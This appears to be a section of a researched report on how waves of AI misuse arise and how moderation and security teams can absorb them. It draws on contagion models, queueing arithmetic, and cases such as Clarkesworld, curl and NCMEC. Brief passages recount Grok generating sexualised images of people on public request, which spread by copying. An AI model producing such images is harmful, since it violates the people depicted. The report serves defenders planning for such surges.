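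The same formula shows how much removing examples can reduce the total. If quick removal halves the ratio from 0.5 to 0.25, the total falls from 200 to about 133. If nobody was copying, removal still helps the victims but prevents no further fakes.

With a ratio above 1, each round of copying is larger than the last. This can't continue for long, because people lose interest or someone intervenes. Sornette estimates that in the 2015 outbreak of the disease MERS in South Korea, each case led to about 3.9 others during one phase of hospital transmission, but to fewer than one from 28 May. A single average can hide such a phase. When Sornette simulated a process whose ratio rose from 0.65 to 1.35 for a while and then fell back, a model that assumed a constant ratio typically estimated it at 0.96. An analyst relying on that estimate would have concluded that copying was always strong, when it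 had been explosive for a short time and moderate otherwise.

### How a shared trigger can look like copying

Suppose a platform normally sees ten fakes a day. A war begins, and people who have never seen one another's work make 100 on Monday, 80 on Tuesday and 60 on Wednesday. In a Hawkes model with a constant baseline, outside causes can account for only about the same number of fakes each day, so the model attributes the rest to earlier fakes. Because the busy days come one after another, copying appears to explain the figures well.

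This error can be very large. *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2013) describes simulated financial data with a shifting baseline and no contagion. A model that assumed a constant baseline put the branching ratio near 1 for almost the whole 14-year series. In *Detection of intensity bursts using Hawkes processes* (2016), one outside burst pushed the estimate to about 1 when the true ratio was 0.3. A model that allowed for the burst recovered the correct value.

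The delays between events can help distinguish an outside surge from copying, which the total rate alone can't do. Copies follow their originals at typical intervals, whereas people responding to the news act regardless of when the last fake appeared. Sornette tested a method that uses these delays to choose between the two explanations. When a simulated outside surge temporarily raised the baseline fivefold, the method wrongly reported a branching ratio above 1, meaning that each event triggered more than one other on average, in only 0.5 per cent of trials. It detected a real episode with a ratio above 1 in 71 per cent.

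Those results assume that the analyst knows how quickly each event's influence fades. In a related test that considered only contagion as an explanation, the false alarm rate during an outside surge rose from 4 to 34 per cent when the influence was assumed to last twice as long as it really did. For AI misuse, the delay between an event and its copies would be especially hard to estimate from daily totals, because someone can copy a fake within minutes.

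### Hate crimes after terrorist attacks

Hate crimes provide some of the clearest evidence that one event can prompt many people to act at once. In *Hate Crime in the Wake of Terror Attacks*, Hanes and Machin (2012) used monthly police records from London, the West Midlands, Leicestershire and West Yorkshire to compare racially motivated crimes against Asians and Arabs with those against black and white people. They did this to account for general changes in hate crime and in how police recorded it.

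After the London bombings of 7 July 2005, crimes against Asians and Arabs rose by 22 per cent that month relative to the comparison groups. The average increase was 16 per cent over the first three months and mostly 5 to 10 per cent over longer periods of up to 29 months. In September 2001, after the attacks in the United States, the increase was 28 per cent in the three areas with usable data. The distant attacks therefore had a similar immediate effect to the domestic ones.

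The increase appeared in London, Leicestershire and West Yorkshire in July 2005, the month of the bombings, as one would expect from a common cause, but monthly totals can't rule out copying within the month. Evidence from the United States links individual crimes more directly to the September 11 attacks. Hanes and Machin cite a survey of newspaper reports that found 100 hate crimes against people of Middle Eastern appearance or origin between 1 September and 11 October 2001, only one of them before the attacks. In at least 30, the offenders mentioned the attacks or accused the victims of being terrorists. Newspapers probably became more likely to report such crimes, which would exaggerate the increase but wouldn't explain what the offenders said.

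*International terror attacks and local out-group hate crime* found in Greater Manchester Police records that hate crimes against Muslims rose immediately after the ten terrorist attacks it studied, and that media reports magnified the rise over the next few days. Continued coverage of an attack can keep provoking people, while coverage of the hate crimes can give them something to copy. A platform could limit the spread of abusive examples without limiting news about the event.

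People may also react differently to the same news. *Hate Crimes in the UK after the Brexit Vote* reports that racial hate crime rose after the 2016 referendum in England and Wales but not in Scotland, where most voters chose to stay in the European Union. After the terrorist attacks of 2017, religious hate crime rose in all three. The study suggests that the referendum result made hostility seem more legitimate to some people. If so, a trigger's effect depends partly on what people think it permits as well as on how many hear about it.

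### The dispute over mass shootings

*Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings* (Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues, 2015) found evidence of copying in the United States. Its data included 176 mass killings with firearms from 2006 to 2013, each with at least four people killed. The researchers estimated that each mass killing prompted 0.30 more on average, with the effect lasting about 13 days. The plausible range was wide, from 0.12 to 0.56. For school shootings, the estimate was 0.22.

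Towers and colleagues let the baseline change over time, which reduces the risk of mistaking a general rise for contagion. They found no sign that incidents close together in time were also close together geographically. This is consistent with national news coverage spreading the effect, but also with a national event prompting several people separately. They found no significant contagion among shootings with three or fewer deaths, which are more common and may get less attention.

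Other researchers found no short-term contagion. In *Mass killings in the United States from 2006 to 2013*, Lankford and Tomek compared the real clusters of killings with clusters in 500 simulations that used random dates. They also compared killings that received different amounts of public attention. They found no short-term effect but did not rule out copying over longer periods. *Random Acts of Violence* describes 323 mass killings from 2006 to 2016 whose timing appeared "memoryless", meaning a recent killing did not make another more likely.

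Towers and colleagues estimated an effect so small that a general test for clustering might not detect it. Their full sample of 232 mass killings, including those without firearms, averages about one every 13 days. With their estimated ratio for that sample, 0.28, the 13 days after a killing would contain only about 0.2 more killings than usual. The negative results are therefore better evidence against strong contagion than against weak contagion.

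By contrast, Boyd and Molyneux (2021), in *Assessing the contagiousness of mass shootings with nonparametric Hawkes processes*, found much stronger contagion. Across four lists of shootings, the branching ratio ranged from 0.46 to 0.90. A ratio of 0.46 implies fewer than two shootings per outside event, while 0.90 implies ten. They did not assume a particular pattern of decay, and they argue that this let them detect copying long after an event. But they assumed a constant baseline, which they acknowledge may be too simple. In the list with the highest ratio, 77 per cent of the supposed copies came more than two weeks after the original. A slow rise in shootings for other reasons could produce a similar result.

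### Anthrax hoaxes and false alarms

In autumn 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American media companies and politicians. Hoaxers then sent harmless powder, and frightened people reported anything suspicious. By 7 November the US Postal Service had responded to almost 12,000 hoaxes and similar incidents, about 654 a day, and had temporarily evacuated 429 buildings, according to a column by Hilden (2001). On 20 December the FBI (2001) said that about 40 people had been charged with anthrax hoaxes and threats.

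Neither figure is a good estimate of the number of hoaxers, because the charges exclude hoaxers investigators didn't catch and the incidents include many honest mistakes. The FBI's director described most of the 2,300 reports his agency received as false alarms or practical jokes, according to Fox News' *Feds Announce Indictment in One of Several Terror Hoaxes*.

Public laboratories had to test the samples whether or not anyone had meant harm. In *Fear of Bioterrorism and Implications for Public Health Preparedness*, Dworkin, Ma and Golash (2003) report that Illinois laboratories tested 1,496 environmental samples and found no anthrax. People had submitted doughnut powder, a frozen dinner and a computer keyboard. One woman submitted an unopened letter addressed to her husband, which turned out to be from his lover. The laboratories trained more staff and extended their hours but still built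 up a backlog, and people calling for results distracted staff from testing.

An official warning may have increased the number of samples submitted. On 29 October the US attorney general and the FBI's director told the public and police to be on the "highest alert". Dworkin and colleagues found that 45 per cent of the samples arrived in the following two weeks, compared with the roughly 17 per cent expected if samples had arrived evenly over the 12-week period. Submissions had already been rising and the news was full of anthrax cases, so the warning probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

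Idaho had no anthrax cases, but its emergency centre received 133 calls about suspicious powder between 8 October and the end of 2001, after none in the previous ten weeks. *Coordinated Response to Reports of Possible Anthrax Contamination, Idaho, 2001* (Tengelsen, Hudson and colleagues, 2002) describes how police, health officials and others held a conference call about each report. They sent only 50 of the 133 for testing, and every test was negative. Three of the 50 involved letters containing threats. Even with so few sent for testing, the laboratory had to train 11 people to help its three microbiologists.

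The hoaxes also show that one crime can trigger others. A hoaxer who posted powder after hearing about the real letters was copying them, which is contagion. But millions of people learned of the letters from the same news reports, so hoaxes could begin across the country at once, as they would with a common cause. Hiding later hoaxes from the public would have done little to stop people who had already heard about the real letters.

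### What carries over to AI misuse

Some AI misuse will probably follow the same pattern as the hate crimes, rising immediately in many places and declining more slowly. False alarms are likely too, as human rights investigators found during the Iran war.

The numbers for violent crime don't apply to AI fakes, since few people will commit a violent crime in response to the news, but making a fake takes minutes and can be done from home. A visible fake can also give people the means to copy it, as Grok's public replies did. On a social network, the branching ratio also depends on how many people the platform shows each example to, so the company can raise or lower it by changing its recommendations.

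AI misuse should be easier to study in one respect than mass killings, which are rare. A platform may record thousands of abusive requests in an hour, although analysts would need to group these by user before looking for copying.

### Grok and the Iran war

For Grok, the most plausible explanation is a public trigger followed by copying, and there is little evidence that anyone directed most of the users. The account's output rose about 14-fold after Musk shared his bikini picture. If there was no copying before then, the rise could have come from a constant baseline with a branching ratio of about 0.93, a 14-fold increase in the baseline with no copying, or a sevenfold increase with a ratio of 0.5. The totals that Conger and colleagues published are consistent with all three.

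The speed of the rise could help show whether users were copying each other. At a ratio of 0.93 copies per image, 63 per cent of the rise would take about 14 times the typical delay between an image and its copy. If users typically took a day to copy an image, that would be two weeks, which is too slow for the Grok wave. If they took an hour, it would be 14 hours. X could check this against hourly counts and its records of what each user had seen. It would also need to compare users with similar interests, because people who look for sexualised images are more likely both to see them and to ask for them.

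All three causes probably contributed in the Iran war, since partisans and profit-seekers had their own motives and could also copy existing fakes. The best evidence of coordination is that dozens of accounts used identical scripts. Cyabra also found fixed groups of hashtags, including one that Iran-linked campaigns had used heavily in 2024. Hashtags are weaker evidence because anyone can reuse them, and a sincere supporter might use the same one for years.

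Cyabra gives another example from 1 March, when the US military released footage of strikes on parked Iranian aircraft. Within hours, accounts that Cyabra judged inauthentic were sharing videos with the claim that the planes were painted decoys. Cyabra attributes the speed and uniformity to central production, but a few hours is also long enough for many people to copy one post.

The order of the posts would be better evidence. If several accounts uploaded the same video before it was publicly available anywhere, they must have obtained it privately. Platforms could look for this using upload times and digital fingerprints of the files, then check whether the accounts shared devices, logins or payments. They could also check whether the accounts posted similar things at the same times on other topics before the war, when they had no common news to react to. Platforms would need viewing records,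 like those X has for Grok, to tell which of the remaining accounts copied a fake and which responded directly to the war.

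## What happens to a defence that is staffed for the average day?

A team staffed for the average day can need months to recover from a ten-day wave. This follows from simple arithmetic, but there is less evidence from real queues, because organisations rarely publish both how many cases arrive each day and how many their staff can handle. The best-documented overloads also mostly involved lasting growth with bursts on top, which calls for different remedies from a single wave.

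### Ten busy days and 111 days of catching up

Suppose a trust and safety team works every day and can handle 1,200 cases a day, each taking equally long. It receives 1,000 a day on average, or 365,000 a year. Its utilisation, the share of capacity the average flow uses, is 83 per cent. If the cases are independent, more than 1,200 should arrive in a day only about once in several million years, so the team seems to have plenty of staff.

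Now keep the yearly total the same but let ten days in a row run at five times the ordinary rate. If b is the ordinary rate, then 355b + 10 × 5b = 365,000, so b is about 901. Each of the ten days brings about 4,506 cases. The team handles 1,200 of them and leaves about 3,306, so after ten days the backlog is about 33,000. Once the wave ends, the team can handle 299 more cases a day than arrive, and it needs about 111 days to catch up. In general:

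Clearing time = D(sb − m)/(m − b)

Here D is the wave's length in days, b is the ordinary rate, s is the wave's rate as a multiple of b, and m is the team's capacity. The numerator is the backlog when the wave ends, and the denominator is the spare capacity on an ordinary day. The formula applies when the wave's rate exceeds the team's capacity and the ordinary rate doesn't.

If the team handles the oldest cases first, the longest wait is about 28 days, not 111, and it falls on cases that arrive as the wave ends. Every case that arrives before the backlog clears has to wait, which affects about 145,000 cases, or 40 per cent of the year's total, with an average delay of about 14 days. Around 100,000 of them arrive after the wave is over, and many of those will have nothing to do with the event that caused the wave.

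The outcome depends heavily on spare capacity. The table keeps the same wave and changes only the size of the team.

| Capacity per day | Utilisation on ordinary days | Backlog after the wave | Days to clear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 | 50% | 27,100 | 30 |
| 1,500 | 60% | 30,100 | 50 |
| 1,200 | 75% | 33,100 | 111 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 35,100 | 355 |
| 950 | 95% | 35,600 | 729 |

Cutting capacity from 1,200 to 1,000 saves a sixth of the staff. The backlog is only 6 per cent larger, but it takes more than three times as long to clear because the cut removes two-thirds of the spare capacity. A team with a capacity of 1,000 clears the backlog a year after the wave began. If one such wave comes every year, a team with a capacity of 950 never catches up.

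### Why the standard waiting-time formula misses this

Managers who plan for queues often use a formula that the British mathematician John Kingman published in 1961. It estimates the average wait when arrivals are irregular but stay below capacity:

Average wait ≈ ρ/(1 − ρ) × (cₐ² + cₛ²)/2 × τ

The wait depends on how busy the team is (its utilisation, ρ), the average time needed to handle a case (τ), and how irregular arrivals (cₐ) and handling times (cₛ) are. Here cₐ is the standard deviation of the gaps between arrivals divided by the average gap, and cₛ is the same ratio for handling times.

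Kingman's formula describes a single worker, so we treat the team as one very fast reviewer who works round the clock and finishes a case every 72 seconds. Independent arrivals make cₐ equal to 1, and we can assume that handling times vary just as much. At 83 per cent utilisation, ρ/(1 − ρ) is 5, so the average wait is six minutes. Even without a wave, the wait rises to about 23 minutes at 95 per cent utilisation and two hours at 99 per cent.

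During the wave, cases arrive at almost four times the rate the team can handle, and the formula gives an impossible wait of about minus 98 seconds. The formula only works for a queue that has settled into a stable long-run pattern, and this queue keeps growing by 3,306 cases a day.

Using averages for the whole year gives a plausible but wrong answer. Utilisation over the year is still 83 per cent, and pooling the gaps between arrivals from all 365 days raises cₐ² only from 1 to about 1.17. The formula then gives an average wait of six and a half minutes, while the true average over the year's cases is about five and a half days. The formula fails here because it requires each gap to be independent of the one before it, and a wave brings tens of thousands of short gaps in a row. The problem does show up in the index of dispersion of the daily counts, which rises from 1 to about 350.

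### What the arithmetic leaves out

A count of waiting cases doesn't measure the harm they do while they wait. If a fake video gets half of its remaining views each day, removing it after one day prevents half of the views, but removing it after a week prevents less than 1 per cent. For videos like this, the team would prevent more harm by starting with the newest cases, though the people shown in the older ones would wait even longer. The same rule would be dangerous in cases where a child's abuser is still at large, because the child is in as much danger on the 28th day as on the first.

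Tired reviewers probably make more mistakes, which create more work. If one decision in 20 is wrong and comes back as a complaint that takes as long as a new case, the team has to do 21 reviews for every 20 cases. Its effective capacity falls from 1,200 cases to about 1,143, and the clearing time rises from 111 to 139 days.

The event that causes a wave can also keep the staff from working. Fact-checkers in a country at war may lose electricity or have to leave home. If a fifth of the team stops work for the ten days of the wave and then returns, the backlog grows by another 2,400 cases and takes about 119 days to clear. If that fifth never returns, the backlog takes about 603 days to clear. Losing staff to exhaustion after a wave therefore delays recovery much more than being short of them during it.

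### Who waits when the team sorts by severity

Most teams would handle urgent cases first rather than the oldest. Suppose 5 per cent of cases are urgent. The wave then brings about 225 urgent cases a day, which the team can easily handle on the day they arrive. The backlog is still about 33,000 cases, but it contains only the less urgent ones. Their longest wait rises from about 28 to 29 days, while urgent cases avoid a wait of up to four weeks.

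With this wave and this team, this works only while urgent cases are below about 27 per cent of the total. If 40 per cent are urgent, about 1,800 urgent cases arrive each day and form a backlog of their own. The team then handles no other cases until about a week after the wave ends.

Sorting also takes time. If a first look takes a tenth as long as a full review, sorting 4,506 cases uses more than a third of the team's daily capacity. If the first look misses one urgent case in ten, about 225 urgent cases from the wave end up among the non-urgent cases, where some wait four weeks.

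The US system for reporting online child abuse shows how hard it can be to spot the urgent cases. Companies must report suspected child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that passes the reports to police. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* records 21.3 million reports for the year. Staff escalated more than 53,000 of them as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger, which is about one in 400, or 145 of the 58,000 reports received on an average day.

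Software does part of the sorting by using digital fingerprints to recognise exact or similar copies of images and videos that an analyst has already labelled. About half of the 29.4 million images that companies sent in 2025 were repeats, as were almost three-quarters of the 26.3 million videos. Seeing fewer repeats helps analysts concentrate on new material, which is more likely to show ongoing abuse.

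Two reports can look alike but differ greatly in importance. *Challenges in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and Shah, 2024) draws on interviews with 66 people at platforms, NCMEC, police forces and civil society groups. It describes a detective with two reports, each about someone who posted a single, decades-old image. Such reports rarely lead to anything further, but sometimes the person who posted the image is abusing a child. The detective has no quick way to tell which report matters.

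The detective spends much of their time on reports that better labelling would have filtered out. Police get many reports of people sharing a well-known meme that shows a naked child, which is illegal but seldom urgent. The reporting form has a box for memes, and police can easily set aside a report when it is ticked, but many companies don't tick it. If nobody at the company has opened the file, some police forces get a search warrant before they look at it, and may then find the same meme.

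Senders can also defeat sorting by exaggerating how serious their reports are. At curl, a free software project that gives security reports special attention, the complaint was that "every report is labeled critical", according to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software. When every report has the same label, the label doesn't help the team decide what to read first.

### Clarkesworld closes its doors

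A permanent rise in cases can produce the same backlog as a wave. If the flow to the team in the example rose permanently from 1,000 to 1,300 cases a day, the team would fall behind by 100 cases a day and have a backlog of 33,000 after 11 months. Temporary staff can clear the backlog that a wave leaves, but after a permanent rise the backlog would grow again once they left, so the team needs either more permanent capacity or fewer cases.

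*Clarkesworld*, an American science fiction magazine, faced both. It accepts stories from anyone and pays 12 cents a word, so some people tried to earn money by submitting stories written with ChatGPT. This is mild misuse, but the magazine's editor, Neil Clarke, published unusually good figures. Fast Company Middle East reports that he banned fewer than 25 people a month for plagiarised or machine-written stories before October 2022, then 50 in December and just under 120 in January 2023. In mid-February, Clarke wrote in *A Concerning Trend* (2023) that 38 per cent of submissions so far that month had led to bans.

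He closed the magazine to submissions on 20 February, after more than 50 had arrived before noon. By then the month had brought 700 legitimate stories and 500 machine-written ones, according to NPR Illinois' *A sci-fi magazine has cut off submissions after a flood of AI-generated* (2023). The magazine typically received about 1,100 submissions a month, as Black Gate's *Flood of AI-Written Fiction Shuts Down Clarkesworld Submissions* notes, citing the New York Times. Legitimate stories arrived in February at almost exactly that rate, about 36 a day, and the machine-written ones raised the total to about 61.

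The magazine therefore closed when submissions reached only about 1.7 times their usual rate, far below the fivefold wave in the example. Clarke seems to have responded more to the trend than to an existing backlog. He had written days earlier that rejecting the stories was simple, but he expected submissions to double their normal number by the end of the month.

ChatGPT gave people the means, but it had come out almost 12 weeks earlier, so its launch doesn't explain the timing. Clarke blamed people with online followings who promoted ChatGPT as a way to make quick money and shared lists of magazines to try. Other editors told him they had the same problem, and magazines that paid well and were always open to submissions seemed to suffer most. This suggests that many people were following the same advice.

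The magazine couldn't stay closed to submissions for long because it keeps few stories in reserve, Clarke said in MetaStellar's *Clarkesworld swamped by AI spam temporary stops accepting submissions*. It reopened in March 2023 with an automatic check that moves suspicious stories to a separate queue. Clarke reads that queue himself, so a surge there doesn't hold up the other readers.

The flood had not subsided by 2025. *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats* (Clarke, 2026) reports an average of 1,233 submissions a month that year, excluding those that led to bans, which was about 130 more than in 2024. Suspicious stories rose by about the same amount, so the number of apparently genuine ones hardly changed.

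The flow of machine-written stories still surges on top of this growth. In May 2025 Clarke described it as "more spikey" than in 2023, and wrote that the magazine had survived surges significantly worse than the one that closed it. During these surges, a genuine story in the suspicious queue may wait up to a couple of weeks. The separate queue protects most writers from the surges, but the lasting growth has given Clarke substantial extra work.

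### Bug reports to curl

A few cases can overwhelm a team if each takes long enough to handle. The curl project maintains a free program for transferring data, and from April 2019 it paid people who reported security flaws. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, ended the payments in January 2026. Shortly before, the project had received seven reports within 16 hours and 20 since the start of the year, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project*.

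Twenty reports in about three weeks is roughly one a day, so 16 hours would normally bring one report or none. Seven in that time would be very unlikely if the reports were independent. But one person may have sent several of them, and the 16-hour period stands out partly because Stenberg picked it.

The number of reports matters less than the work each one takes. A false report about a program's code can look convincing, and someone who knows the code has to work through it to show that the flaw doesn't exist. As an illustration, if three people each spend two hours on a report, seven reports take 42 hours, more than a working week for one person. In a blog post quoted in LWN's *Stenberg*, Stenberg wrote that false reports sometimes took a long time to debunk and had a serious effect on the team's mental health.

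He had tried milder measures first. LWN reports that he asked people to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports until people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming had some effect, but not enough.

The overload at curl came from a lasting rise in reports, with bursts, and Stenberg responded by ending the bug bounties that gave people an incentive to send them. In its notice, the project blamed the rewards for encouraging people to make up problems "in bad faith" and said that valid reports were still welcome, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. Some of the people who sent false reports may have believed what a chatbot told them, so only part of this was misuse. The project also could not simply refuse all AI-assisted reports, because Stenberg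 knew of more than a hundred good ones that had led to corrections, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*.

### When the reports are right

ITPro writes that other free software projects are also receiving large numbers of poor AI-written reports. There seem to be no comparable counts for those projects, so we can't tell whether the increase is temporary or lasting.

Accurate reports create a different kind of overload. A maintainer who has shown that a report is false can close it, but a real flaw still needs a patch, a test and an announcement. Ten correct reports may therefore take a team much longer than ten false ones, and the team can't safely ignore the correct ones. The rush of fixes in October 2026 shows how such work can fall within a short period, whatever part AI played in it.

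Maintainers can also look for flaws themselves. According to a May 2026 update to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Anthropic's Project Glasswing offered free software projects access to its latest model through the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports such projects. Looking for flaws themselves gives maintainers more control over when the work arrives, but doesn't reduce the number of patches they have to write.

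The increase in correct reports could be temporary. Old programs contain flaws that people have missed for years, and AI may find many of them quickly. Once maintainers have fixed those, the rate of reports should fall to the rate at which programmers introduce new flaws. But if AI also helps programmers write much more code, they could introduce flaws faster. A project that assumes the increase is temporary might hire temporary help and still need it two years later.

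### A flood of AI reports to NCMEC

Reports to NCMEC linked to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. Most of the 2025 increase came from one company's search of its own data, so it is weak evidence of a surge in misuse.

NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a wake up call* (2025) said that AI-linked reports had risen from 6,835 in the first half of 2024 to 440,419 in the first half of 2025. News stories and a press release for a Senate bill wrongly took this to mean that AI-made abuse images were spreading at that rate.

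In January 2026, a Bloomberg investigation, reprinted in The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), revealed that most of the reports came from Amazon, which had been checking its AI training data against a list of known abuse images. Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that Amazon sent NCMEC about 380,000 reports in the first half of 2025, and none involved AI-made material. The reporting form had a single box for "Generative AI", which companies ticked for anything from a newly generated image to an old one in training data.

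Amazon's AI division sent NCMEC an average of 84 reports a day in 2024 and more than 2,000 a day in the first half of 2025. The 2025 total was over 1.1 million, so the second half must have brought nearly 4,000 a day. Amazon said that it had set its scan to catch too much and that this produced a high percentage of false matches, so many of the reports may not have concerned abuse images. NCMEC could not check them because they didn't include the file or its fingerprint. In Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon says it warned NCMEC in 2024 that it would not have enough information to make reports anyone could act on.

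Without Amazon's 380,000 reports, NCMEC's figure for the first half of 2025 falls to 60,000, which is still almost nine times the total for the first half of 2024. For the full year, the other categories that NCMEC lists add up to about 330,000 reports. About 182,000 of these involved people who possessed AI-made abuse material, generated it or tried to. In most of those, a user had put an existing abuse file into an AI tool. NCMEC counts only about 7,000 reports of people generating or possessing AI-made material. Better detection at AI companies may account for part of the increase.

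None of these figures shows a wave like the one in the worked example, because yearly and half-yearly totals can't reveal a bad fortnight. Amazon's reports reflected a change in reporting, and the remedy was better information rather than more analysts. Pfefferkorn asked NCMEC to replace the single box with more specific options. NCMEC replied that it was modernising the system over several years, but that its reports would still be only as good as the information companies chose to include. By early 2026, NCMEC had seen significant improvement in the reports from Amazon's AI division.

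The rest of the growth in NCMEC's workload looks permanent. Reports of adults approaching children online for sexual purposes rose by 158 per cent in 2025 to 1.4 million, partly because a 2024 law required companies to report them. The increase of more than 850,000 was several times the 182,000 reports that involved people using AI on abuse material. Stanford's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* had already found in 2024 that the number of reports overwhelmed officers. About 1.9 million reports in 2025 concerned people or places in a particular US state, an average of 5,200 a day for the police to sort. A short wave of AI misuse would add reports that police have little or no spare capacity to handle.

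## How can defenders arrange extra capacity for a surge?

Defenders can keep spare staff all year, move people from other work, pay contractors to stand by, borrow help from other organisations, or let automatic tools decide more cases. Spare staff are ready on the first day, but defenders must also pay them on quiet days. Moving staff costs little, but the backlog in their usual work grows. Contractors and partner organisations may be busy with the same event, and automatic tools make more mistakes when a company loosens their thresholds. Governments and industry bodies have set up arrangements for terrorist attacks, elections, riots and cyberattacks, but most of these provide warnings, plans or legal powers. Among the main ones, only the EU Cybersecurity Reserve pays for extra people.

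### How much spare capacity to hold

The economic rule is to add capacity until the next unit costs as much as the harm it is expected to prevent. That harm depends on how often triggering events occur and how severe they are.

The team in the backlog example can handle 1,200 cases a day and faces a ten-day wave in which cases arrive at five times the ordinary rate. Suppose that capacity for another 100 cases a day costs £200,000 a year, and that each case does £1 of harm for every day it waits. Both figures are invented. The table shows how much harm each addition should prevent in an average year.

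| Increase in daily capacity | One wave a year | One every two years | One every ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 to 1,300 | £545,000 | £273,000 | £55,000 |
| 1,300 to 1,400 | £327,000 | £163,000 | £33,000 |
| 1,400 to 1,500 | £218,000 | £109,000 | £22,000 |
| 1,500 to 1,600 | £155,000 | £78,000 | £16,000 |

If a wave comes every year, the team should grow to 1,500. If one comes every two years, it should grow to 1,300, and if one comes every ten years, it shouldn't hire anyone. Severity matters just as much. If the yearly wave only doubled the ordinary rate, the first addition would prevent about £34,000 of harm, far less than it costs.

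Contractors on call can still be worthwhile when waves are rare. If a firm charges £20,000 a year to stand by and £50,000 each time the team calls it in, it costs an average of £25,000 a year when a wave comes once every ten years. That is less than the £55,000 of harm the first addition prevents, provided the contractor turns up.

### Why sharing helps less than it seems

Suppose ten teams each receive an average of 100 cases a day, with a standard deviation of 10. If each keeps spare capacity of two standard deviations, together they have room for 200 extra cases. If their loads are independent, the variances add up to 1,000, so the standard deviation of the total is about 32. A shared reserve of about 63 cases then gives the same protection, with less than a third of the capacity the teams held separately. But if their loads rise and fall together, the standard deviation of the total is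 100, so the shared reserve has to be 200 cases and pooling doesn't reduce the capacity needed.

Past records can make sharing look safer than it is. In a quiet year the ten loads may be almost independent, so a contractor that plans from that year's data will hold a reserve of about 63. That reserve will be too small if a war begins and all ten clients call on the same day.

Moderation contractors that serve several platforms risk being needed by many clients at once. So do incident-response firms, which help clients after a break-in, because a flaw like React2Shell exposes many of those clients within hours. A client should therefore ask how many others can call on the same staff, and pay for guaranteed hours instead of a place in the queue. Sharing staff works better between teams whose surges have different triggers, such as one that handles charity scams and one that handles election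 fakes, if the staff can do both jobs.

The EU Cybersecurity Reserve is a shared pool of private security firms paid to help with the response to major cyberattacks and the first stages of recovery. The European Commission's *ENISA to operate the EU Cybersecurity Reserve* (2025) announced €36 million for it. A fact sheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA (2025), shows the Reserve running from 2025 to 2027. Split evenly over three years and 27 member states, the budget comes to about €440,000 per country per year. EU institutions and some non-EU countries can also ask for help. The Reserve could do a lot for one country under attack, but much less for each country if all 27 needed help at once.

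The Reserve is cheaper to keep because governments can convert unused expert days into preventive work. There seems to be no public account of the Reserve responding to an attack, so its results are unknown.

### Sharing fingerprints instead of staff

Sharing reviewers helps least when the same material reaches every platform together, because each reviewer can work for only one platform at a time. Sharing the digital fingerprints of videos helps most in that situation, since every platform can use the same fingerprint at once.

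The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body, adopted its Content Incident Protocol after the 2019 attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. When an attacker's own footage was spreading, GIFCT alerted its member companies, which could then share digital fingerprints of it. GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity* lists nine uses of the protocol after a prototype for Christchurch, from Halle, Germany, in October 2019 to Pirkkala, Finland, in May 2025.

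After the stabbing attack in Pirkkala, the protocol was active for about 26 hours and members shared 53 fingerprints, all of videos, according to GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2025). GIFCT ended the protocol partly because of members' reports about attempts to upload new versions. It did not publish how many copies the fingerprints helped block, which would be the best measure of success.

In September 2025 GIFCT replaced the protocol with three types of response (GIFCT, 2025). One covers footage or other material made by the attacker, another covers attackers who had a significant online presence but didn't film the attack, and the third covers events where the facts are still unclear. GIFCT activated its framework 14 times in 2025 and 28 times in 2026 up to 10 November. The wider scope explains some of that increase. But GIFCT activated the response for attackers' own material ten times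 in 2026, almost as many as the 11 activations under the two older categories for such material from October 2019 to May 2025. Six of the ten fell between 14 September and 21 October, and each needed a formal decision by GIFCT's board, so the coordinators can face a surge too.

Fingerprints would help less with many waves of AI misuse. They work well when thousands of people repost one fake. In the Grok wave, users made millions of different images, and the fingerprint of one would not have matched another.

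### Election hotlines and the value of a date

The EU's Rapid Response System gives platforms outside help in finding abuse around elections. It is part of the Code of Conduct on Disinformation, a set of voluntary commitments by technology companies, and runs from four weeks before voting day until a week after the election. Fact-checkers and researchers flag posts or accounts, and the platforms check them against their own rules but don't promise to act. Platforms first used the system for the European Parliament elections of June 2024, and later for national elections in countries such as France, Romania, Germany and Poland. X left the Code in 2023 and doesn't take part in the system.

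The most detailed results come from Ireland's presidential election of October 2025. O'Brien and Culloty (2026), in *Are Tech Companies Meeting Obligations to Protect Elections?*, report that their team flagged 177 items and platforms acted on 87. Platforms acted on all 49 items of illegal content, mainly photographs of ballots, but on only 38 of the other 128 items (30 per cent). They acted on 13 of the 26 AI-generated items and 13 of the 85 items of other election disinformation.

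TikTok responded fastest, in six hours on average, while LinkedIn took about 20 hours to respond and then took no action. In the most serious AI case, a fake news report showed the leading candidate withdrawing three days before the vote. YouTube quickly closed the account that had posted it.

The team flagged only about five items a day, so this didn't test how the hotline would handle a surge. It does show that faster reporting achieves little when a platform thinks a post is within its rules. The hotline adds people who look for abuse, but the platform's reviewers still have to judge what those people find. International Media Support's *Reporting harmful content* (2026) also found low rates of action on flagged posts, particularly disinformation about the war in Ukraine. Platforms responded better to straightforward rule violations in Moldova.

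When a company knows the date of an event in advance, it can book moderators who speak the language, train them and postpone their holidays, but it has to use that time. During Ireland's election, platform representatives often seemed unfamiliar with the campaign, and TikTok didn't update its election fact-checking page. German authorities prepared more actively, according to Democracy Reporting International. The regulator for online platforms organised stress tests and set up channels for reporting incidents.

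Some elections are called with less notice. Malta held a snap election in 2026, and MedDMO's *Ex-post analysis of the Rapid Response System during Malta’s 2026 general elections* says its local monitors joined the system at short notice. They learned about the process from colleagues in Cyprus, who had just started it for their own election. A four-week window can also open too late, because the AI-made ads in the US midterms had been running for months by then.

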